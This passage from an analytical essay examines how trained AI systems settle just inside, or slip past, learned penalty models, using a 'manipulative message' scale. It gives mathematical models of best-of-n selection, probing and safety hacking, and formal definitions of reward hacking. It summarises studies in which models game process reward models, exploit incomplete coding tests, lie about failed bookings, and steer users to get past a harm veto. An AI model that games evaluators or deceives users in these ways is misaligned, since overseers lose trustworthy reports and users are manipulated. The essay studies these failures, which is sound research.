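If a developer trains her penalty model 35 times and the line always falls between messages 51 and 53, that doesn't show that manipulation begins there. All the runs used the same labels and probably started from the same pretrained language model, so their results may match because they share the same mistakes.

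Toxicity classifiers can agree closely without being accurate. On average, two ToxiGen models agreed on about 92 per cent of the texts in DynaHate, a dataset designed to challenge classifiers. But the published model they were meant to match classified only 58 per cent of those texts correctly, and a model that labelled every text harmless would have done almost as well.

The same thing happens with questions that have definite answers. When Zhou and colleagues tested yes/no questions about short passages, their runs were right 85 per cent of the time on average. A pair of runs agreed on 94.8 per cent of the questions and were both right on 82.4 per cent, so both were wrong on 12.4 per cent. When one run made a mistake, another repeated it about 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 15 per cent if their mistakes had been independent. Some of the shared mistakes may be errors in the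 answer key, but retraining the model could not identify them.

Retraining 35 times with different seeds but the same labels also doesn't show how much the labels themselves depend on chance. If 60 per cent of potential annotators would call message 52 manipulative, two developers who each ask a separate panel of three will get opposite majority labels 46 per cent of the time.

Models also disagree about clear cases, so disagreement between runs doesn't prove that a message is borderline either. A single model that separately estimated how divided annotators are would help, but it may not learn to do this from comparisons alone. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports that reward models trained on split votes had smaller gaps between their rewards than those trained on a single preferred answer, so the gap can reflect disagreement among annotators. But when the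 researchers gave the model a second output for variance, that output mostly tracked the reward until they added data to anchor it.

An epistemicist could use the spread of lines from 51 to 53 to estimate where the next run's line will fall, but not how far any line is from the true limit of "manipulative". For a supervaluationist, a line at 48 remains permissible even if no run produces it, because the runs show only what one training procedure does with one set of labels.

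## Mathematical models of optimization against a hidden line

Retraining can move a penalty model's line by several messages, but a system in training faces only one version at a time. As the approval example showed, the system can settle just inside that version's line without being told where it is. A few simple mathematical models show how this happens and how little information the system needs.

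### Picking the best unflagged message

That example is simpler if message x gains x/100 and every message above 52 incurs a penalty of 2. Message 52 then totals 0.52, message 53 totals −1.47 and message 100 totals −1, so message 52 is the best choice. Any penalty above 0.48 gives the same result, because message 100 gains only 0.48 more than message 52.

A system can get there by blind sampling. Suppose it writes n drafts at random, discards the ones that the model flags, and sends the highest of the rest. To keep the mathematics simple, let x be any number from 0 to 100, with all values equally likely. The message it sends is more than d below the line only if no draft falls in the stretch of length d just under 52. A single draft misses that stretch with probability 1 − d/100, so all n miss it with probability

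(1 − d/100)ⁿ.

The average distance from the line is the area under this curve from d = 0 to d = 52, which is

100/(n + 1) × (1 − 0.48ⁿ⁺¹).

The second factor allows for the chance that the model flags every draft, in which case the system sends message 0. With ten drafts this factor is 0.9997, so the average distance is close to 100/(n + 1), or about 9 for ten drafts, 1 for 100 and 0.1 for 1,000. If the system can send only whole-numbered messages, a set of 1,000 drafts will miss message 52 about five times in 100,000.

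The approximate formula doesn't contain the number 52, so if retraining had put the line at 48, the same procedure would have ended up just as close to 48. The procedure also works when the system seldom writes drafts near the line, but if such drafts are a tenth as common, it needs ten times as many drafts in total to get equally close.

A system with poor control over its output does best to leave a wider margin before the line. If its messages can land anywhere within five of the one it aims at, it should aim at 47, because aiming one message higher adds 0.01 to the average gain and 0.2 to the average penalty. A system that lands within one message of its target can aim at 51.

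Similar results hold when a developer limits average risk instead of penalising each message. *Safety Game* (2025), which treats the choice among a language model's possible replies as an optimization problem, proves that the best mix of replies uses the whole risk allowance. If any were left over, the system could send a safe fallback reply slightly less often and a riskier, more useful one slightly more often, which would make its replies more useful on average while staying within the limit. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a corresponding theorem for sequences of decisions, showing that when a safety limit changes the best solution, that solution reaches the limit exactly.

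### Replacing the sharp penalty with a graded one

In the approval example, a penalty in proportion to the classifier's score moved the best message from 52 to 35, which might make a graded penalty seem safer. With the simpler gain and the same score, the total for message x is

x/100 − w / (1 + exp(−(x − 50)/5)),

where w is the weight of the penalty. As before, the total peaks where the penalty and the gain rise equally fast. If s is the score, its slope is s(1 − s)/5, so at the peak

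s(1 − s) = 0.05/w.

For w = 2 the right-hand side is 0.025. The smaller solution, s = 0.026, is the score of message 32, and the larger solution is a local minimum. Message 32 is twenty messages milder than the optimum under the sharp penalty, and only just inside the borderline region.

For w = 0.5, the total has a local peak of 0.34 near message 40. But the score never exceeds 1, so the penalty never exceeds 0.5. Message 100, a clear violation, therefore totals 0.5 and is now the best choice.

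| Weight of penalty | Best message with a sharp penalty above 52 | Best message with a graded penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 52 | 100 |
| 0.67 | 52 | 100 |
| 0.68 | 52 | 38 |
| 2 | 52 | 32 |
| 3 | 52 | 30 |

A heavy enough graded penalty produces milder messages, but it has to be heavier than the sharp one to prevent the worst message. The best choice can still change suddenly, moving from message 38 to message 100 when the weight drops from 0.68 to 0.67. *Safety Game* proves a similar instability in its own setting, where a tiny change in a reply's estimated usefulness or in the risk limit can switch the best solution.

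Limiting the average score causes a different problem, because the best policy can then include occasional clear violations. If the limit is 0.1, the system gains 0.390 by always sending message 39, the highest message that scores below the limit. It gains slightly more, 0.391, by sending message 38 about 98 per cent of the time and message 100, a clear violation, the other 2 per cent.

A sharp line is one source of trouble, but the outcome also depends on how much a violation can gain, the maximum penalty for it, and whether the developer penalises each message or only limits an average.

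### What "locating" the line can mean

A system's messages can settle at 52 even if the system doesn't represent the line at all. In the sampling model, the drafts are random and the penalty model removes the ones above 52, so selection alone can explain where the messages settle. The system might be unable to predict whether the penalty model would flag message 60.

A system might instead be able to predict the penalty model's verdicts, including those on messages it has never sent. Researchers can look for this ability separately from its misuse. For example, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) scores a model's written reasoning on coding tasks separately for predicting what an automatic evaluator will accept and for identifying a way to exploit the evaluator.

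A system that predicts where an uncertain line lies can be more cautious than one shaped by selection. Suppose it gets one chance to send a message and knows only that the line is equally likely to be at 44, 48, 52, 57 or 63. Message 44 is safe in every case and brings 0.44. Message 48 has a one-in-five chance of a penalty of 2, which cuts its average total to 0.08. The system therefore does best by sending message 44, eight messages short of the actual line at 52. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies a similar problem, in which people don't know which classifier a decision-maker is using but share a probability distribution over the possibilities.

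Hiding the line thus restrains a system that gets only one guess, but does little against one that can submit a hundred drafts. Secrecy can also be a poor defence in strategic classification, the study of how people change their features to get a favourable decision. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) points out that people who can't see a credit-scoring rule try to learn it and then game what they have learned. The paper defines the "price of opacity" as the difference in prediction error between a hidden classifier and a public one, when both are designed to withstand gaming, and gives a condition under which hiding the classifier makes it less accurate. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models people who can't see the current classifier and so respond to a weighted average of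 past ones. Hiding the classifier can leave the decision-maker worse off in this model too.

The most demanding sense of "locating" is deliberate probing, in which a system sends a message to learn where the verdict changes. Suppose the system in the last example can send many messages and tries message 60. The model flags it, and the system receives −1.4, which is 1.84 less than message 44 would have brought. Knowing that message 52 is safe adds 0.08 per message, so it takes 23 later messages to make up the loss from that one probe. Deliberate probing therefore makes sense only for a system that will send many messages and can give up reward now for more later.

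Selection, accurate prediction and probing can all leave messages bunched just below the line, so the bunching alone doesn't show which of them produced it.

### Borderline cases and missed violations

A system that always sends message 52 exploits the penalty model by settling every borderline case in its own favour. A system could also find a clear violation that the model scores as acceptable, such as a calm message full of invented test results. On a single scale, exploiting borderline cases takes the system no further than message 52, but a missed violation can be as bad as message 100 or worse.

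A system that samples drafts blindly can still send violations that the penalty model fails to penalize. Suppose that one draft in 1,000 is a clear violation of this kind, and that it brings the largest possible gain. The system will send such a draft if it samples one, and the probability of at least one appearing in n independent drafts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Drafts | Average distance below the line if no missed violation turns up | Chance of sending a missed violation |
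|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 1% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.03 | 95% |

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses this procedure in general. It uses "safety hacking" for any case where the chosen output passes a learned safety filter but violates the true criterion. If a share ε of drafts is unsafe, passes the filter and outranks all other drafts, then safety hacking occurs with probability at least 1 − δ once the system writes ln(1/δ)/ε drafts. This holds for any ε above zero, so a filter with a tiny average error can still fail almost every time if the system writes enough drafts.

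One model separates contamination, the unsafe drafts that the filter lets through, from amplification, the tendency of the ranking to pick them. In one simulation, 39 per cent of drafts are safe and pass, 1 per cent are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the rest. The safe drafts that pass have a true reward of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2. But the reward model's errors are five times as widely spread for the unsafe drafts, so these tend to get the very highest scores. Picking the top-scoring draft that passed led to an unsafe choice 2.3 per cent of the time with one draft and 99.96 per cent of the time with 8,192. Picking at random from the drafts that passed kept the rate near 2.5 per cent, regardless of the number of drafts.

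Sampling more drafts doesn't always make things worse, because it can favour the safe drafts if they have the higher top scores. Wachi and colleagues found this with one of the two reward models they tried on real language-model outputs. Their theory assumes the drafts are independent. A system that revises its drafts in response to the scores might amplify the filter's mistakes more strongly, but they don't establish that.

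Extreme errors matter in reinforcement learning too. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats a learned reward as the sum of true value and an error, and assumes that training penalizes the system for departing from its original behaviour. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning very large errors are not especially rare, some policies achieve arbitrarily high rewards with almost no improvement in true value. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, optimizing the reward does raise true value. A developer can't tell which case applies from a penalty model's average accuracy.

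Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough expected error in the reward model guarantees low regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one. But they also show that a reward model with low error on its data can still lead to a policy with high regret, mainly because optimization moves the system towards behaviour that was uncommon in the data.

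Missed violations may also follow a pattern. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) starts from five assumptions, one of which is that an evaluation covers only some aspects of quality, and derives that an optimized system will put too little effort into the others. By this reasoning, a penalty model that responds only to pressure would permit calm messages with invented figures and also push a system towards them.

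### The formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and its value is the total reward it earns on average. Two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders, so that

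J₁(A) < J₁(B) and J₂(A) > J₂(B),

where J₁ and J₂ are the values under the two reward functions. If one is the learned proxy and the other is the true reward, some change that looks like an improvement to the proxy is really a deterioration.

They illustrate this with a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the robot gets equal rewards for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, it never strictly prefers a plan that leaves fewer rooms clean. If it gets a reward only for the attic, it prefers cleaning only the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, so this proxy is hackable.

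A sharp line through a gradual series is hackable in a less obvious way. Leaving out the gain, let the true reward for message x be −x/100, so that every message is slightly worse than the one before. Let the proxy be 0 for messages up to 52 and −1 for the rest. Among policies that always send the same message, no reversal is possible, because a message with a higher proxy reward than another must be on the permitted side of the line while the other is not, and so its true reward is higher too. A reversal is possible when a policy mixes messages. Sending message 0 half the time and message 53 half the time has a true value of −0.265 and a proxy value of −0.5. Always sending message 52 has a true value of −0.52 and a proxy value of 0, so it ranks higher under the proxy but lower under the true reward.

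Skalse and colleagues prove that this is normal. If a system can adjust its policy slightly in any direction, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them ranks all policies equal. A policy's value under each reward function is a weighted sum of how often the system does each thing. Unless one sum is constant or the two always rise and fall together, some small adjustment raises one and lowers the other. In the example, the adjustment is to send message 52 a little less often and messages 0 and 53 a little more often. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent hacking, because small adjustments are still possible among them.

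Hacking is easier to avoid when the list of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues state a theorem that every such list has a useful proxy that isn't hackable and doesn't simply reproduce the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding a condition, because it fails when every policy on the list only mixes messages 0 and 100 in some proportion. Any two reward functions that distinguish these policies at all will rank them either identically or in exactly the reverse order, so every such proxy that differs from the true ranking is hackable.

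Hackability is a strict standard because it also counts cases where the proxy undervalues good behaviour that the system would never have discovered. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that one can't tell from hackability whether the resulting policy is beneficial or harmful.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that depends more on the outcome. The proxy must correlate with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy, such as the system before training. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. In one of the paper's simulations, average vehicle speed is a good proxy for short journey times under ordinary driving. Optimizing it leads self-driving cars to block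 the on-ramps, so that motorway traffic speeds up while the cars behind them wait indefinitely.

Applying this definition to the message series requires deciding where manipulation begins. Let the base policy send all 101 messages equally often, and let the proxy be the gain minus 2 for every message above 52. If manipulation begins above 48, the true reward is the gain minus 2 for every message above 48. Its correlation with the proxy is 0.87, so the proxy looks good. But the optimized system, which always sends message 52, gets a true reward of −1.48, while the base policy averages −0.53, so the system is reward hacking. If manipulation begins above 57, the optimized system gets 0.52 and there is no hacking. Of the five cut-offs used earlier, the system is reward hacking under 44 and 48 but not under 52, 57 or 63. A supervaluationist should therefore say that the system is a borderline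 case of reward hacking. Safety hacking has the same difficulty, because Wachi and colleagues assume that every output is either truly safe or truly unsafe.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a policy must improve the true reward if it raises the proxy by enough while staying close to the base policy. If manipulation begins above 48, a policy that sends all the unflagged messages equally often meets their condition, even though four of those messages are manipulative, but a policy that always sends message 52 does not. Another way to limit optimization is to stop it early. In the experiments of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), early stopping always prevented the decline but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average.

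### Whether borderline conduct is a violation

If message 52 is truly borderline, it is hard to say what the system has done wrong by sending it. The rule prohibits manipulation, and it isn't true that message 52 is manipulative. The developer could have put the line at 57 without misusing the word, and message 52 would then have been well inside it. On this view, there is no more accurate line for the system to have crossed, though saying that it "exploits" the developer's line suggests there is. An epistemicist can answer that the hidden limit may lie below 52, in which case the system is breaking the rule, but she can't show that the limit is there.

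Even if we grant its premises, the objection still needs an argument that an act is fine to do when it is not definitely prohibited. If it isn't true that message 52 is manipulative, it isn't true that it is acceptable either. In *Vague Value*, Dougherty treats saving a friend instead of thirteen strangers as a borderline case of a permissible act. Bales (2017) asks whether anyone should choose options whose permissibility is indeterminate, presents a counterexample to two existing answers, and offers two new ones.

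The system's behaviour at message 52 can be criticised by appealing to graded harm. Suppose the harm from each message is twice the share of annotators who would object to it. About 60 per cent would object to message 52, so its gain minus its harm is −0.68. The same calculation gives 0.27 for message 32 and almost exactly 0 for message 0. By this measure, the system has done worse than if it had sent the mildest message every time, and we can see this without deciding where manipulation begins. In *Ethics in the Gray Area*, Peterson defends a moral view that fits this argument, on which some acts are partly right and partly wrong.

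The reply depends on the weight given to harm. With a weight below about 0.87, message 52 would rank above message 0. Annotators' objections are also only a rough guide to harm, so counting consequences is more convincing. Suppose engineers open the log 30 per cent of the time after message 32 and 10 per cent of the time after message 52, and 40 of every 1,000 changes have a serious fault that only the log reveals. For every 1,000 changes, the engineers then catch 12 faults after message 32 and 4 after message 52. Any single message has less than a 1 per cent chance of making a difference, but 1,000 of them let through eight more faults. Practical Ethics' *Vagueness and Making a Difference* discusses the same structure in buying factory-farmed chicken, where one purchase is very unlikely to make the outcome worse although many together do. This establishes that the system's conduct does harm,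 but not that it broke the rule, which was about manipulation rather than missed faults.

Repetition alone doesn't turn borderline cases into a definite violation. This is a problem for another reply, which appeals to the pattern of conduct. A colleague who settled every doubtful expense claim in her own favour, for example, would seem dishonest even if each claim were defensible. But suppose 1,000 engineers receive message 52. All 1,000 messages are manipulative on the cut-offs at 44 and 48, and none are on the other three. "The system has manipulated somebody" is therefore no closer to being true than after one message. The same holds for any learned line that is an admissible precisification. Everything the model permits is acceptable on that precisification, so no collection of permitted messages definitely includes a violation.

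A model whose line isn't admissible offers no such protection. Suppose the only open question about "manipulative" is whether a calm message with one invented figure is worse than a frantic, truthful one. Both messages are borderline, because some precisifications prohibit only the first and the rest prohibit only the second. Since every precisification prohibits one of them, a system that sends both with the model's permission has definitely manipulated someone, although it is indeterminate whom. Trained classifiers make mistakes even about clear cases, so some of them probably permit combinations like this.

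The pattern might also be objectionable as a way of making decisions. J. Robert G. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, holds that when it is indeterminate what an act will lead to, a rational agent must resolve the matter capriciously and at random, but that each choice then constrains later ones. A system that always sends message 52 is consistent, but its choice isn't random, because training favoured whatever brought the most reward. Random choice wouldn't make the system more restrained, though. If it picked one of the five cut-offs at random and then went right up to it, it would send message 52.8 on average. Moss, in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, objects to Williams's theory and denies that rationality makes essentially long-term demands of this kind. If she is right, the sequence of choices isn't irrational in itself, and a critic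 has to find fault with the individual choices.

The remaining complaint is about fairness. The engineer loses out in every doubtful case, and she had no part in deciding how to settle them. Whether that wrongs her depends on what the developer owes her, which neither the meaning of "manipulative" nor the mathematics of selection determines. The complaint doesn't excuse missed violations, because those are clear cases.

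## Training experiments and incidents: do systems find the evaluator's boundary?

In the mathematical models, an optimized system either settles just inside a penalty model's line or gets clear violations past it. Researchers have tested related predictions by training language models against learned evaluators. Most of these experiments use tasks with a right answer that the evaluator sometimes gets wrong, so they are good evidence about missed violations but weaker evidence about borderline cases.

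### How the true score rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training keeps raising a learned score after the quality it stands for stops improving. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as the true measure of quality. They used this score to label pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. Then they optimized a language model against each proxy, either by picking the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning.

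To measure how far optimization had moved the language model, they used its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original. This is the average of ln(new probability / original probability) over the answers the optimized model gives. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

d(α − βd) for the best of n answers, and

d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains wear off. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25, when d = 2.5. Picking the best of n answers gives a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak takes about 1,400 answers. By 60,000 answers, the gold score has dropped to 1.16, although the proxy score is still rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to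 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

Proxies trained on more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Penalizing divergence had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

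The decline must have come from larger or more systematic proxy errors on the unusual answers that optimization favoured, because light-tailed errors independent of true quality would still have let the gold score rise.

Nothing in this experiment is vague, because the gold model gives every answer an exact score. The setup resembles the world as an epistemicist describes it, except that the experimenters can look up the hidden truth. A supervaluationist version would need several gold models that agreed about clear cases and differed about the rest. Optimization might then raise scores from some gold models and lower scores from others, and there would be no fact about whether the answers had improved. The proxies also had no cut-off for answers to gather below. A decline in quality went unnoticed, and the best-of-n results show that selection alone can produce such a decline.

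*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these curves to methods that learn from comparisons without training a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The most that any system can gain over its starting point is

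σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the allowed divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a response is relevant to a given prompt. The K term applies because a system that stays close to its original behaviour can't select very strongly. The M term applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about the rest. The best of N normally distributed rewards exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 ln N), so the benefit of comparing more responses grows very slowly. If σ and p are both 1, the limit is 3.9 with 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 with a million.

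Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results. The rule describes how much gain the data can support, so it levels off as K increases, whereas Gao and colleagues' curves turn down. The limit also holds when annotators' choices are noisy, but the theory treats the noise as error about an exact reward, and annotators might split over message 50 because there is no exact answer.

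### High scores for wrong answers

In mathematics, anyone can check the final answer, so an evaluator's mistakes are easy to see. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They trained a small language model on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. The training algorithm, GRPO, generates several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

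With one process reward model, Skywork-1.5B, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4 per cent. With another, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The system had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

The Qwen evaluator checks for mathematical mistakes, and this sentence contains none, so in a sense the system followed the rule but failed to do the task. A penalty model used alone has the same weakness, because a system can avoid the penalty for manipulation by never requesting approval. The developer in the message series prevents this by also rewarding approvals.

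The Skywork score rewarded elaborate but faulty reasoning. To find out how much of the gain during training came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained system's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained system had scored 0.246, so they attribute 43 per cent of the gain to style. This estimate is rough, because rephrasing may lower the score for other reasons. But in an earlier test, rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the score from a larger Skywork model by an average of only 0.02. A developer who tests an evaluator only on ordinary outputs could easily miss a weakness that training exploits.

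A deliberate attack can miss a weakness that reinforcement learning finds. The researchers searched for strings of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) that would raise the scores of faulty solutions. They raised the Skywork-1.5B score from 0.24 to 0.95, but the best string they found for the Qwen evaluator lowered its score. Reinforcement learning then found a single empty sentence that earned a perfect score from the same evaluator.

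The target here was clear, but it was measured incorrectly. Wrong solutions passed unnoticed, and nothing suggests they clustered near a boundary. Selection is enough to explain the results, since the researchers didn't measure whether the system could predict its scores.

### Predicting the evaluator before exploiting it

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* did measure prediction. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems and rewarded it for the share of tests its programs passed. The tests were incomplete, and a program could fool them in three ways, such as returning an object that counts as equal to anything the tests compare it with. The researchers measured the true score with a complete set of tests that they did not use in training. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and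 less than 0.1 on the complete ones.

At intervals during training, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of programs and asked whether each one solved its problem, whether it would pass the tests, and what would explain any difference. The model saw no test results, and two other language models graded its replies. Its assessments of correctness crossed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, its predictions about the tests at step 47, and its reasoning about exploits at step 103. Sustained hacking began only at about step 164. By the end, the model's programs scored 0.86 on the incomplete tests, while their true score had fallen from a peak of 0.49 to 0.12.

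The order alone proves little, because many abilities improve during training and the thresholds are partly a matter of choice. Comparing checkpoints, or copies of the model saved at different stages of training, is more convincing. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5 per cent of programs were hacks, those with the highest scores on the questions had a hack rate of 37 per cent 20 steps later, compared with 5 per cent for those with the lowest scores.

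The researchers also changed the tests partway through. When they blocked two of the three exploits, the model switched to the remaining one, which accounted for 85 to 91 per cent of its hacks. When they rewarded it using the complete tests, the hack rate fell from 40 to 3 per cent, but its answers to the questions barely changed. After they restored the incomplete tests, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps; it had taken 164 the first time. Evidently, the model had kept some of what it had learned about the evaluator even while it was rarely hacking.

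To test whether this knowledge contributed to the hacking, the researchers suppressed the related patterns in the model's internal activity. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy without an evaluator fell only from 61 to 59 per cent. Ordinary failures also increased, so suppression isn't a clean way to prevent hacking, but the drop in hacking suggests that the model was using its predictions.

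This is the best evidence here that a system can locate an evaluator's boundary, in the sense of predicting its verdicts. It doesn't show that the system probed deliberately, because ordinary variation among the programs could have supplied the necessary trial and error. The target also wasn't vague, since the complete tests gave every program a definite score. Programs that passed the incomplete tests but only partly satisfied the complete ones became more common for a while, but outright hacks replaced them once the system could exploit those.

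### More hacking on ambiguous samples

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images, or refuse if the request was risky. They deliberately included ambiguous cases. A language model had sorted the samples into four levels of risk, and the researchers treated no risk as benign, high risk as risky, and the two levels between as ambiguous.

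The clean training set had 649 samples, and the ambiguous version had 906, of which 260 were ambiguous. The test sets had 320 and 512 samples, and 182 samples in the larger set were ambiguous. Another large model judged whether each response was reward hacking, for instance by refusing a question that the reference response answered normally. The table gives the percentage of responses judged to be hacking.

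| Reward | Model size (parameters) | Clean data | Ambiguous data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based only on whether the model refuses | 2 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 |
| | 4 billion | 33.2 | 39.3 |
| Also checks words from a reference response | 2 billion | 25.5 | 30.6 |
| | 4 billion | 16.6 | 19.9 |
| | 8 billion | 14.5 | 19.5 |
| | 32 billion | 11.9 | 15.8 |
| Also checks words describing the image | 2 billion | 27.7 | 36.7 |

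The rate is higher with ambiguous data in every row. Any single difference could easily be chance. For example, with test sets of these sizes, the 5.5-point difference in the top row has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The consistent direction is more persuasive, but the rows are not independent because the researchers used the same test questions throughout.

The cause is harder to identify. Under the simplest reward, a model earned 2 points for refusing an ambiguous request and 0.5 for answering it, but the reference responses answered these requests and added a brief safety note. The reward therefore gave more points for refusals that the judge was likely to count as hacking. Yao and colleagues say they made this reward asymmetric on purpose, and conclude that the problem lies in the reward's design. But the difference between clean and ambiguous data remained even under the second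 reward, which favoured answering ambiguous requests, so the extra points for refusing can't be the whole explanation. The ambiguous questions may also be harder to answer well.

"Risky" is a vague word, so this target was at least partly vague. But a medium risk level assigned by one model doesn't show that competent people would hesitate over whether to refuse. Many of the failures were also unnecessary refusals, which are the opposite of gathering just inside a line, since a system that refuses everything is as far from the risky side as it can be. The experiment supports locating by selection, because training favoured the responses that scored well, and it didn't measure whether the models could predict their scores.

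Yao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect trouble near boundaries. They cite *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) as proof that reinforcement learning naturally focuses on ambiguous prompts, which they say are the most vulnerable to reward hacking. But Heckel and colleagues use "ambiguous" for a prompt that the system currently gets right some of the time. A maths problem it solves in half its attempts is ambiguous in this sense, even though the answer is definite. Their argument is about how quickly a system learns, not reward hacking, and they recommend giving more weight to prompts on which it usually fails.

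Their algebra is still useful for thinking about a learned line. When each answer either passes or fails, and a share ρ of the answers to a prompt pass, GRPO gives that prompt an effective weight of √(ρ(1 − ρ)), while RLOO, another common algorithm, gives it ρ(1 − ρ). Both weights are highest when half the answers pass. A prompt at that point has about 5 times the weight of one with a 99 per cent pass rate under GRPO, and about 25 times under RLOO.

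Suppose a system is rewarded only for avoiding a flag, and its drafts are spread evenly over messages 43 to 62. With the line at 52, half of them pass, so the verdicts have the greatest possible influence on training. That influence fades once nearly all the drafts are at or below 52. The same would happen with a line at message 10, which everyone considers acceptable. The verdicts affect training most on requests where the system's drafts fall on both sides of the evaluator's line, and these need not be requests people find borderline.

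### A veto on harmful conversations

An older experiment comes closest to a prohibition on manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. In one task, an assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error. After training, the assistant often lied and said the booking had succeeded.

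The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini review the training conversations and remove any in which it judged the assistant's behaviour harmful. They tried four versions of this veto. One graded harm on a five-point scale and removed conversations above a cut-off, much like a penalty model that draws a sharp line. Another kept the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. The veto often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best.

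In the booking task, the assistant no longer learned to lie, but it learned to discourage users from booking at all. For example, it might ask whether someone really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This got around the veto, and the researchers consider it harder to detect than a lie, which the user would eventually discover.

"Harmful" is vague, so this veto had a vague target. The steering also looks borderline, since asking about the weather can be good advice, but the assistant asked because the booking had failed, and it hid the failure. Someone who had seen the error message might call this a clear case of manipulation that the veto model missed. Checking this would have required ratings from people who knew about the error. The main results also give the frequency of each behaviour, not how close the conversations came to the five-point veto's cut-off, so it isn't clear whether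 the assistant, which got past the veto, settled just inside it.

In two other tasks, users wanted encouragement for harmful plans or agreement with their political views. The veto removed much of the harmful material from the training data, leaving mostly borderline conversations that it had classified as harmless. The model still learned to produce harmful responses consistently. One likely reason is that most versions of the veto discarded conversations without penalizing the model for them. If a developer rewards messages up to 52, prefers the higher ones, and ignores the rest, the system may learn that more pressure is better and continue past 52. This failure differs from the one in the mathematical models, where crossing the line reduces the system's reward.

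The training method relied on random variation to discover better-rated behaviour, so selection alone could have produced the steering. The systems did learn to distinguish between users. In the therapy task, when only 2 per cent of simulated users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them and to behave appropriately with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change. A developer who looked only at the average message could also miss manipulation of a small group.

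Williams and colleagues found the same basic rise in harmful behaviour when they trained Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. Both results support the claim that rewarding approval can teach deception. Neither covers the change from lying to steering under a veto, and confirming that change would need an independent replication with real users.

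### Two observations outside the laboratory

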